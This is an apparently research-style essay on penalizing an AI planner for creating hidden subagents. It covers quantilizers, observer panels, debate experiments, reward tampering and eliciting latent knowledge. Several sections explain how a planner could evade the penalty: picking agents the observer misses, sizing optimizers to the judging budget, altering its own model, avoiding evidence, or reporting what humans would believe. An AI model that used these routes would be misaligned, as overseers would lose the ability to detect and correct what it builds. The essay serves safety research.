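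Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 equally likely plans create agents, and those 1,000 also score highest. With a q of 0.001, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 1,000 plans, so without a penalty every plan it might choose creates an agent. The bound doesn't help here, since ε/q is 0.001/0.001, or 1.

With a penalty and an observer who recognizes 990 of the 1,000 agents, the plans that create those 990 fall far down the ranking, and the 10 that the observer misses stay at the top. A maximizer picks one of these 10, so it still creates an agent despite the penalty. The quantilizer again picks from the top 1,000 plans, which are now the 10 hidden ones and the 990 best harmless ones, so it chooses a hidden plan 1% of the time. This equals the maximum that the bound allows, which is the hidden plans' probability in the base distribution, 0.00001, divided by 0.001.

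The result depends on q:

| How the planner chooses | Chance of creating an agent without a penalty | With a penalty that misses 10 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |
| Random pick from the top 10 (q = 0.00001) | 100% | 100% |
| Random pick from the top 100 (q = 0.0001) | 100% | 10% |
| Random pick from the top 1,000 (q = 0.001) | 100% | 1% |
| Random pick from the top 10,000 (q = 0.01) | 10% | 0.1% |
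| Random pick from all plans (q = 1) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a q of 0.001, quantilizing alone does not reduce the risk, and neither does the penalty alone if the planner is a maximizer. Together they reduce it by a factor of 100. A quantilizer gets the full benefit of an observer who is right 99% of the time, as long as q is large enough to include plenty of harmless plans and small enough to exclude the penalized ones. A larger q makes the average plan worse.

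One percent may still be too high. MIRI reported Taylor's version of the bound for costs, under which relying on a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, or at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound limits how much more likely a disaster becomes, but not how bad it is. If one hidden optimizer did damage worth a million points, a 1% chance of creating it would mean an average loss of 10,000 points, which is more than any delivery schedule is worth.

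The designers also need to know ε, which they could estimate by checking plans drawn from the base distribution. To be 95% confident that no more than one plan in 100,000 contains hidden agents, they would need to check about 300,000 plans and find none. The checkers must also be able to recognize agents that the observer in the formula misses. Running the plans in a simulation might reveal prediction errors, but if the gap is a verdict difference and the checkers share the observer's model, they could check all 300,000 plans and miss every hidden agent.

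### Repeated choices

The million-plan example covers a single choice, but ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper. Suppose the planner makes a new delivery plan every day, with an independent 1% chance of picking a hidden plan. The chance that it has created at least one agent reaches 50% after 69 days and 95% after about 300. A single agent may be enough to do the damage, since it can keep acting after the planner switches to another plan.

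Choices that are harmless individually can be more dangerous in combination. Suppose an unrestrained optimizer consists of ten software modules, and on each of ten days the planner picks a module for some ordinary purpose. In the base distribution, the module that fits the optimizer has a one in ten chance each day, so the chance of picking all ten is one in ten billion. With a q of 0.1, the quantilizer may make each of these modules up to ten times as likely. If the module that fits the optimizer scores highest every day, the quantilizer is certain to pick all ten.

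Each of those choices stays within its own bound. The general limit for m separate choices is ε/q^m, which here is 10^-10 × 10^10, or 1. An observer who judges each day's plan separately also has nothing to penalize during the first nine days, because no agent exists yet.

Quantilizing the whole ten-day sequence as one plan solves this. The probability of assembling the optimizer is then at most 10^-10/0.1, or one in a billion. But the planner performs much worse. Suppose each day's score is normally distributed in the base distribution with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other days. Over ten days, picking from the top 10% every day scores about 17.5 points more than an average draw, while picking from the top 10% of complete sequences scores only about 5.5 more. The planner also has to sample and compare whole sequences, which is hard if later choices depend on events that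 haven't happened yet.

### When the base distribution is poor

A trusted distribution in which hidden agents are common gives no protection, because the bound only multiplies ε by 1/q. If 2% of the trusted plans create agents that the observer misses, and q is 0.001, the bound is 20, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Hidden agents could easily be this common with the commercial optimizer described above, if people install the package routinely and the observer knows its code well enough to treat it as a device.

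*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example of this problem, with five possible outputs, a base distribution over them and two flawed scores. One score overrates outputs that are rare and bad. The other makes its largest error on an output that is common in the base distribution. A method limited to small departures from the base distribution ended with a true reward of 0.603 under the first score. Under the second, its true reward was about 0.042, while the flawed score was 0.870. A small departure was enough to exploit the second score's error because the overrated output was already common. A quantilizer's bound has the same weakness, although this method isn't a quantilizer.

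Even ordinary actions can be risky. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also do badly when typical actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. People's plans might do both great harm and great good, and be acceptable because the two roughly balance. A quantilizer could multiply the harm by up to 1/q without increasing the good to match.

Nobody can write down the exact distribution of things a person might do. Carey points out that a quantilizer trained on human demonstrations has only a sample from that distribution and only approximates the behavior it is supposed to copy. An event that never occurs in the demonstrations may still occur when the trained system makes a mistake, so the bound for the ideal quantilizer may not hold for the trained one.

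Carey tested such systems on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep hopping forward. A system trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, a score-maximizing system trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Carey counted this against the system's true performance.

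The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. At hopping, the quantilizer with a q of 0.01 also clearly beat a system that imitated the human players, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. Pinball was the only task for which Carey's theory gave quantilizers a performance guarantee. None of the tasks involved creating another agent, so the experiments support quantilizing as a defense against a flawed score in general, but they don't test how rare hidden agents would be among the plans that people trust.

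## Choosing whose model sets the penalty

Checking the base distribution for hidden agents doesn't help much if the checkers share the observer's blind spots, so the designers also have to consider whose model to use. They can't expect a definition of "agent" to settle the choice. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong called identifying subagents in general a very tricky unsolved problem and said he felt it was unsolvable. If he is right, designers who want the penalty have to choose an observer and accept some mistakes. Besides the planner itself, the candidates are human overseers, a fixed model that the designers train separately, an idealized observer with unlimited computing power, and a panel.

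### What to look for in an observer

Five criteria seem to matter most:

- Accuracy about consequences. The observer should foresee that the warehouse controller will launch copies of itself.
- A verdict that tracks the danger. A system that would work around people's attempts to stop it should score high, and a thermostat should score low.
- Independence from the planner. The planner shouldn't control what the observer learns about a plan, and the two shouldn't have the same blind spots.
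- Stability over time. A plan's penalty should change only if its expected consequences change.
- Cost. A planner may compare a million plans, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about eight working years.

The first two conflict, because a model that predicts more of what will happen has less need to describe things in terms of goals. Designers can reduce the conflict by splitting the observer's model into a forecaster, which predicts what the plan will lead to, and a judge, which measures how much agency is in the forecast. They can then replace the forecaster with a better one without changing what counts as an agent. But someone has to translate the forecast into terms the judge can use, and the translation may leave out the agent.

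### Human overseers

People need a forecast, in ordinary language, of what the new system would do if somebody tried to change it or switch it off. They are likely to miss agents unlike any they have met, such as Armstrong's thousand pieces of communicating code.

People also see agents where there are none, which would lead to penalties on plans that create nothing the designers wanted to prevent. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of rain and wind, which people used to explain as the work of gods. Shah also says that things tend to seem less intelligent once we understand them. For example, someone who can instantly name the weekday of any date seems impressive until they explain the method. People may therefore become less likely to call a system an agent as engineers explain how it works, even if the system stays the same.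 The rule could prevent this by specifying whose judgment counts and fixing their knowledge as of a particular date, but the planner would then have to predict what those people would have said.

As the planner gets stronger, its overseers will increasingly rely on explanations of plans they couldn't have worked out themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well weaker judges do in this position. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In a comparison called consultancy, one copy argued for a single statement, which might be the false one, and the judge could ask it questions.

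The judges were eight AI models that score below Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks and 507 people without relevant expertise, who were spread over several versions of the experiment. The judges chose a statement before the arguments and again afterward. By design, about half the people started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
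| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |

The changes for people under consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 under debate were not statistically significant. The other four were.

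A planner that explains its own plan to an overseer is in the consultant's position, and consultancy didn't help people. They did better when an equally strong system argued the other side, but individuals were still right only 57.6% of the time on questions where guessing gives 50%, which is poor protection against a search over a million plans.

People's more confident answers were more often correct. In the pooled debate results, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A cautious rule could therefore apply the full penalty unless a confident overseer judged agency to be low. But only 27.6% of answers reached a confidence of 85, so the full penalty would apply to most plans, including many harmless ones.

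Every question in the study had a right answer. The results therefore suggest that debate could correct some of an overseer's prediction errors, but they don't show whether debate would help with verdict differences.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used coding and logic problems to test when a strong critic helps a weaker AI judge. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, where it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In one of the other pairs, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, which has no critic, but in only 31% with a critic. An overseer who could never find a hidden agent alone may therefore still be useful if a critic can point to the line of code that rents outside computers and the overseer can confirm what it does. The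 critic stops helping once the overseer can't follow the evidence.

### A fixed model

The designers could instead train a separate model on examples of agents and devices and then freeze it. They would have to give it each plan and forecast in a form similar to its training examples. The model would use little enough compute to run on every plan, and it would always produce the same output for the same description.

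The choice of model could matter a lot. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports how three AI judges checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts that reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem is supposed to test. Judges from the Gemini and Claude families flagged 26.4% and 25.8% of the solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, because it responded to stricter rules by flagging more. If models differed this much about agency, switching from one to another could nearly double the number of plans that incur a penalty.

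The judges' remaining errors were mostly misses, since a judge can't recognize a shortcut on a problem beyond its ability. As the planner became more capable than a fixed observer, the observer would probably fail in the same way. It would keep penalizing the same harmless thermostats while missing more and more of the new agents.

A fixed model has a clear advantage in that some of its errors cancel out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge need not be more capable than the models it compares, because any bias that stays the same cancels out. Subtracting the do-nothing baseline does something similar for the penalty. Suppose the fixed model counts every thermostat as 0.2 of an agent. Thermostats that already exist add nothing to the penalty, because they are also counted in the baseline. But installing a new one still adds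 0.2, and creating an agent the model fails to recognize adds nothing.

Retraining the model could close the gaps people have found, but would make it less stable. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asks what it would take for a question-answering system to be better informed than any simpler computation. No fixed system can be better informed than every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated one, so Christiano considers a family of systems whose power grows with the complexity of what they assess. Scaling the penalty's models in this way is a good plan for the forecaster but a risky one for the judge, which may stop classifying things as agents as it gets better at identifying the mechanisms behind their behavior.

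### An observer with unlimited computation

An idealized observer with a complete description of the plan and the world would make no avoidable prediction errors, so no planner could predict better than it does. But someone would still have to specify how it decides what counts as an agent. If it counted only the systems it couldn't predict as devices, it would find no agents, like Dennett's Martians, and the penalty would be zero for every plan. If it compared all computable explanations by length, the interpreter would cap the probability of agency at a level that depends on the choice of programming language. The penalty might also apply to a thermostat if that language made the thermostat's goal easy to describe.

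Nobody can run this observer, so the planner would have to approximate it. The observer actually used would then be the approximation, which would have its own gaps, and the planner could become more capable than the approximation.

Even the claim that an observer is ideal depends on someone's point of view. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from another person's perspective unless that person believes Alice knows everything they know. Christiano is hopeful that a better definition could remove this dependence, perhaps by defining justified belief directly, but considers that a hard problem.

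An idealized observer is more useful as a forecaster, or as a standard for training one. The designers would still have to choose a group of people, but they could then aim for the verdict that group would reach with a perfect forecast and plenty of time to ask about it.

### Choosing the observer by purpose

Designers have a reason to prefer some frames to others, although Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. The penalty is meant to keep the AI system from creating systems that people can't control, so "agent" in the penalty could mean anything that the overseers could not predict or correct without attributing goals to it.

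Choosing by purpose is common elsewhere. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats a goal as something the observer assigns to a system. A robot's designer might take the goal from the specification, while a biologist might use one to represent a hypothesis about an organism's evolution. An overseer's job is to correct systems, so the goals that matter most are those that would interfere with correction. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to stop administrators from accessing its weights, which is a goal an overseer needs to recognize.

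This definition also accounts for the human observer's limits. If the overseers can fix a warehouse controller by editing one rule, they don't need to think about its goals, and no penalty applies. The penalty applies if the controller would find a way around the edit, because the overseers would then need to think about its goals.

Shah's post contains a serious objection. Attributing goals to a system may predict its behavior well because the system really pursues them, or only because the observers don't understand it well enough to predict it any other way. In the second case, the attribution is weak evidence about whether the system is dangerous. Unfamiliar but harmless machinery would then incur a penalty, and a planner could lower its penalties by teaching the overseers how its creations work. This would be good if the overseers could then correct the system, but not if it only seemed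 less mysterious to them.

Another problem is that the danger usually lies in situations nobody has observed. Shah's example is a tic-tac-toe program that looks up its moves in a table. It plays exactly like one that searches for the best move, until the rules change so that three in a row loses. An overseer who had seen only ordinary games could describe both programs as trying to win.

Shah made a related point in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), which defends the view that a system is an agent only relative to an observer. Shah argued that a goal-based model may predict everything a system has done so far, but that we need a further reason to expect it to work in new situations. jbkjr replied that we can require the model to work in new situations too, and agreed that this takes extra assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah accepted the reply.

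The word "correct" in the definition helps here because the overseers can use it to decide which new situations to ask about. Suppose they know an optimizer's code well enough to predict its ordinary deliveries without mentioning goals. If the definition covered only ordinary predictions, the optimizer would not be penalized. But they can also ask what it would do if they cut its budget, changed its target or switched off its main computer. If they can only work this out by supposing that it will look for money or computers elsewhere, it counts as an agent. The forecaster still has to get these cases right, which requires information about how the optimizer works.

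Choosing by purpose is therefore a good reason to use the overseers as the judge, but not as the forecaster. This doesn't make agency objective, since more skillful overseers could correct more systems without thinking about goals. The penalty also covers only systems with goals, so a plan that released a virus might incur no penalty.

### Combining several observers

A panel would let the designers use observers with different weaknesses. The designers would have to give each member the plan in a form it can use and choose a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the lowest, the mean or the highest.

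In the following invented example, a human overseer, a fixed model and a very strong predictor each score four plans for agency. The value column shows how useful each plan is for organizing deliveries.

| Plan | Value | Human | Fixed model | Strong predictor | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat script | 83 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Trained and frozen policy | 90 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
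| New company | 92 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| General planning program | 95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.9 |

The planner can also draw up the schedule itself, which is worth 80 and creates no agent. With a λ of 20, the final scores are:

| Plan | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Thermostat script | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 |
| Trained and frozen policy | 88.0 | 82.7 | 76.0 |
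| New company | 88.0 | 80.7 | 74.0 |
| General planning program | 89.0 | 81.7 | 77.0 |

The planner chooses a different plan under each rule. Under the minimum, it builds the general planning program, although two of the three observers scored that program at 0.8 or more. Under the mean, it installs the frozen policy. Under the maximum, it draws up the schedule and rejects a harmless thermostat script that would have been more useful.

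Suppose the designers would accept the schedule or the thermostat script but want to prevent the other three plans. With the maximum, no value of λ selects the script, the better of the two, because it beats the schedule only if λ is below 15 and the general planning program only if λ is above about 17. With the mean, the script wins if λ is between about 26 and 30. With the minimum, it wins whenever λ is above 70, because the strong predictor gives the script a score of exactly zero and the other plans slightly higher scores.

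The minimum works here only because the strong predictor still assigns some agency to the general planning program. If it learned to predict the program entirely as a device, the minimum would fall to zero, and no λ would stop the planner from building it. The mean would fall only from 0.67 to 0.57, and the maximum wouldn't change.

The trade-off is easiest to see with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose each of three observers misses 10% of agents and wrongly flags 10% of devices, and their errors are independent.

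| Penalize if | Agents missed | Devices wrongly penalized |
|---|---|---|
| All three say "agent" (minimum) | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two say "agent" (majority) | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one says "agent" (maximum) | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Real observers tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct, and formed every panel of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, at three times the cost. A planner's search would make shared mistakes more harmful, because it favors plans that every panel member fails to flag.

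The members therefore need to differ from one another. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven AI judges did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when they contained different models, but not when every member was a copy of the same model. Requiring three copies of one model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. It seems safer to collect separate verdicts and combine them by a rule than to ask for a consensus.

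### Who gets a place on the panel

Even if the maximum misses fewer agents as the panel grows, the panel should not include every possible observer. Any deterministic system is optimal for some combination of beliefs and goals, so at least one possible observer would give a rock, a thermostat or a printed schedule the top score of 1. Every plan that adds one such thing would lose the full λ. With a λ of 20, the general planning program would score 75, the thermostat script 63 and the schedule 60. They would rank in the same order as without a penalty, so the planner would still build the program. Any such plan worth less than 20 points before the penalty would score below doing nothing.

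The minimum has the opposite problem, because some possible observer can predict everything without attributing goals to anything and would score every plan zero. The mean would depend on how much weight the designers gave each kind of observer. Whichever rule they use, the designers have to decide which observers to exclude.

One option is to restrict the goals that an observer may attribute to a system. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* lists a restricted space of goals among the properties of goal-directed systems. Christiano suggests a more general test for attributing beliefs, that the attribution shouldn't do the "hard work" itself. An observer who treats a rock as an agent by copying the rock's whole behavior into its supposed goal would fail this test. Christiano admits that it isn't clear which attributions are reasonable and calls this the most informal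 part of the definition.

The designers could also give more weight to observers who predict well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is true. An equal vote can go wrong if the member with the true theory is in the minority. Relying on whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but it gives a veto to a single member with an implausible theory. Bengio and colleagues instead multiply each theory's predicted probability of harm by the theory's probability given the data, and use the prediction of the theory with the highest product.

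Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a cutoff. Their planner admits the most probable theories until together they account for more than a fraction β of the probability, and then plans for the worst case among them. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
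| B | 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.117 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The weighted mean is 0.186 and the maximum is 0.9. Bengio and colleagues' rule selects theory B and gives 0.3. Cohen and Hutter's rule also gives 0.3 if β is 0.95, because A and B together have enough weight, but 0.9 if β is 0.995. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their planner can also hand a decision to a human mentor, and always does so when its worst-case estimate is zero. A panel could similarly consult a person whenever its most cautious member rules out every useful plan.

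These methods are good at removing poor forecasters. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the true theory comes to dominate the others if it starts with some weight. But their proof assumes that no two theories make identical predictions. Two observers who make the same predictions but reach different verdicts would keep the same relative weights forever. The designers have to choose between them on other grounds, such as which one would be responsible for correcting the system.

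## Whether the planner's own model can be trusted

The planner that wrote a plan knows it better than any outside observer does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give the example of a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could find. Someone who wants to tamper with the camera thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An equally skilled observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with it.

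The planner may also understand more of the data that it and its overseers both see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its laser measurements to a person who can't interpret them. Asking the planner whether a plan would create new agents should also take little extra computation, because it already has to predict each plan's consequences to work out the plan's value.

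Using the planner as the observer means trusting its predictions, its judgment of what counts as an agent, and the readout, which turns its internal state into an answer the penalty formula can use. The predictions deserve the most trust, because a planner that forecasts badly will usually do its task badly. Friedl and colleagues cite a proof that an agent that acts optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned how that environment works. But no real planner is that good, and a delivery planner can do its job without learning what its creations do after the last parcel arrives.

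### Why the planner may see only a device

A bigger problem is that the planner may classify an unrestrained optimizer as a device rather than an agent. If a plan to commission the optimizer includes its code, the planner is in the same position as the engineer who had read the triangle's program. It can describe the optimizer as a device with "it runs the program in step 12", which might take 5 bits. Describing the optimizer by its goal, "it gets parcels delivered as cheaply as possible", might take 20. If both descriptions predict the same behavior, the Bayesian test gives odds of 2^15, or about 33,000 to 1, that the optimizer is a device. With a λ of 20, the penalty for creating it is then less than a thousandth of a point.

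The planner has made no prediction error, so later observations would not correct the verdict.

The effect is weaker if the planner lacks the compute to simulate the optimizer for every plan. A planner that compares a million plans may screen them with rough predictions such as "this program will find a way to deliver the parcels", and simulate only the most promising few. It would treat the same optimizer as an agent during the screening and as a device during the final check. A rule that used the planner's classification would have to specify which stage counts.

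### Judging with a smaller budget

One repair is to make the planner judge agency with a small, fixed amount of computing, so that it can't simulate every system. An optimizer that looks ten moves ahead, with four options at each move, has about a million sequences to check. One that looks twenty moves ahead has about a trillion. If the budget covers a billion, the planner can simulate the ten-move optimizer and classify it as a device, but it has to predict the twenty-move optimizer from its goal, and so classifies it as an agent. The penalty then applies to the stronger optimizer, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted.

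The designers still have to choose the budget, and a planner can build something just small enough to fit, such as an optimizer that looks ten moves ahead during the judged period and twenty afterward.

The judging process also must not explain the optimizer's behavior by reusing the planner's earlier simulation of it. The planner may have used its full computing power on that simulation before the judging begins, and looking up the stored result takes almost no computation. The judging process still needs the planner's forecast, because that is the behavior it has to explain.

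The planner can also simulate more on a fixed computing budget as its methods improve. If it discovers how to find the best move without checking every sequence, it may become able to simulate the twenty-move optimizer. The designers can prevent this by fixing the judging program as well as its budget, but that program is then an outside observer, even though it runs on the planner's hardware.

### Leaving the verdict to a fixed test

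The designers could accept this and use the planner only to make predictions, then use a separate fixed test to decide whether the new system counts as an agent. The planner would predict what the system does normally and how it would respond to interventions, such as losing its main computer. The planner's mechanical understanding now helps, because a planner that can simulate the system can also simulate it with that computer switched off.

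Someone still has to choose which interventions to test. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals lead to the same best behavior in every training situation, a training method based only on performance may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal in other situations. An observer faces the same ambiguity with a new system, which may behave like a harmless device under every intervention tested and differently under one that wasn't.

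If the planner knows which interventions the test will use, its search will favor systems that pass. The designers could instead draw the interventions at random after the planner has submitted its plan. If a system would work around 30% of all possible interventions, a test of ten random ones would miss this 2.8% of the time. If it would work around 5% of them, the test would miss this 60% of the time, so the test is much weaker against systems that work around few interventions.

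This repair leaves the designers trusting the planner's predictions, the fixed test and the readout.

### When changing the model pays

So far the planner's model has stayed the same, but a planner may be able to retrain itself or choose what it learns. How this affects the penalty depends on whether the formula uses the planner's model at the time it chooses a plan or the model it will have later.

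Suppose the planner can alter its own model, at a loss of 2 points, so that the model later classifies the optimizer as a device. If the penalty depends on the later model, altering the model and commissioning the optimizer scores 95 − 2 = 93, which beats the schedule's 80. If the penalty depends on the current model, the same plan scores 95 − 2 − 20 = 73, which is 2 points less than without the alteration.

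*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the same choice for reward functions, the programs that score an agent's results. In its gridworld, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. The user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself.

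| How the agent scores future states | What the best agent of this kind does |
|---|---|
| With whatever reward function is installed at the time | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| With today's function, allowing for how changes to it would affect the agent's later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| With today's function, ignoring how changes to it would affect the agent's later actions | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and collects diamonds |

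Everitt and colleagues extend this to rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs, much like a penalty based on the planner's model. An agent that takes later changes into account may have a reason to protect its current predictive model, even from improvements, while an agent that ignores them has no reason to influence the model at all. A planner that ignores later changes would let its designers retrain it to recognize more agents, and would not retrain itself to recognize fewer.

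These results assume that the planner's model affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if overseers inspect the model and act on what they find, because the agent could then influence them by changing the model. Inspecting the model, which a readout requires, could therefore bring back the incentive to tamper with it.

### When ignorance pays

Even if the penalty uses the current model, the planner might gain by not finding out what it is about to build. Suppose it can commission a software package worth 95 points that has a 45% chance of being an unrestrained optimizer. It can check first without losing any points. If the package is an optimizer, the planner will draw up the schedule instead, for 80 points. Checking gives an average of 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 95 = 88.25 points.

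| Rule, with a λ of 20 | Score without checking | Average score with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize in proportion to the probability | 86.00 | 88.25 |
| Penalize only if an agent is more likely than not | 95.00 | 88.25 |

The planner gains 2.25 points by checking under the proportional rule but loses 6.75 under the threshold rule, so under the threshold rule it is better off not knowing. The formula's use of expected agency matters because a rule that counted only the agents the planner had explicitly predicted would have the same flaw as the threshold, since it would never penalize a planner that never looked.

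The proportional rule works because the planner can't expect honestly gathered evidence about a fact to move the fact's probability in a particular direction. This doesn't hold for verdicts, because the planner may know in advance that studying the optimizer's code will give it a mechanical explanation and lower its verdict from 1 to nearly 0.

If the planner could study the code on Monday and choose a plan on Tuesday, its estimate of what commissioning the optimizer is worth would rise from 75 to almost 95 between the two days. A planner that allows for this change has a reason on Monday to avoid the code, so that it won't later choose a plan that it now rates below the schedule. A planner that ignores the change may read the code for some ordinary reason, such as fixing a bug, and commission the optimizer the next day, when the penalty has disappeared without the planner trying to escape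 it.

Everitt and colleagues also describe scoring results with the reward function that would have been in place if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. A penalty could likewise use the model the planner would have had under such a policy. Reading the code would then not affect the penalty, but it would also leave out useful facts the planner had learned. It seems better to let the predictions improve and hold only the verdict fixed, which is another reason for a separate test.

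### When the planner's concepts change

A fixed test can still stop working if the planner starts describing the world differently. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model, and a goal defined in one ontology may have no clear meaning in another. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

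Two models can encode the same belief differently. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictive model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If a test read the first number as the probability that a new system is an agent, switching from the first model to the second would cut the penalty from 18 points to 2, even though the planner's belief had not changed.

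De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, so that the old goal can be used to value every new state. A good translation preserves predictions, so translating a state into the old model, predicting what happens there and translating back should give roughly the same result as predicting directly in the new model.

He tested this with an agent whose model was a corridor of four squares and whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learned that there were five squares. The best translation matched the old ends to the new ends almost perfectly, so the goal still made sense. It matched the new middle square about equally to the two old middle squares. If the designers had attached a 20-point penalty to the second of the four squares, the agent would lose about 10 points for standing in the new middle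 square.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The program also found several different solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. In an agency test, two translations may preserve predictions equally well but disagree about which systems are agents, and the method would give no reason to prefer either.

### Getting the forecast out of the planner

Even if a planner predicts everything correctly, in concepts that people share, its designers might not learn what it predicts. Christiano and colleagues call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people.

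Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People can't see this in the picture, but the predictor must represent it somehow to forecast the picture. The designers therefore train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence, but two kinds of reporter would do equally well on them. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the picture and the actions. Their answers differ only when something would fool the person, and people can't provide correct answers for those cases. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator does better because it copies them.

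Suppose the planner predicts that the warehouse controller will rent outside computers. If the designers ask whether it will, a direct translator answers yes, but a human simulator answers no if an overseer reading the plan would have missed it. The penalty then misses whatever the overseer would miss, even when the planner predicted it. For the verdict on whether the controller counts as an agent, however, designers who have chosen a human judge want to know what that person would say, as long as the simulated person has seen the correct forecast.

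Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with unambiguous answers and say they aren't trying to clarify the concept of agency. Their problem includes whether the controller will rent computers, but it may not include whether the controller is an agent. Even a complete solution would only forecast what the controller will do.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes several ways to favor the direct translator and gives a counterexample to each. Limiting the reporter's computation looks promising, since a translator can look up an answer while a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But if the predictor's model has 10^13 variables, translating it may take more computation than simulating a person. So if the designers limited computation for both the planner's verdict and its reports, the verdict could improve while the reports got worse.

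Another idea is to penalize reporters for waiting until the predictor has worked out the final picture. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is settled before what happens to the diamond, so a reporter can avoid the penalty by reporting that belief instead of what actually happens.

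### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Friedl and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it gives whatever the system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that has no preference among systems that perform equally well may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.

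The result for a perfect evaluator shows only that training *may* go wrong, not how often it will. It also covers only feedback that depends on behavior, so methods that examine a model's internal workings might avoid this failure. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, which sets aside the problem that de Blanc described.

Methods that don't rely on human answers to hard questions have had mixed results in experiments. Some involve training a model on easy questions in the hope that it generalizes, while others look for answers that are consistent according to the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that such methods do well on standard datasets, but they found that none was reliable under any of three harder conditions. An agency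 penalty could easily involve all three conditions.

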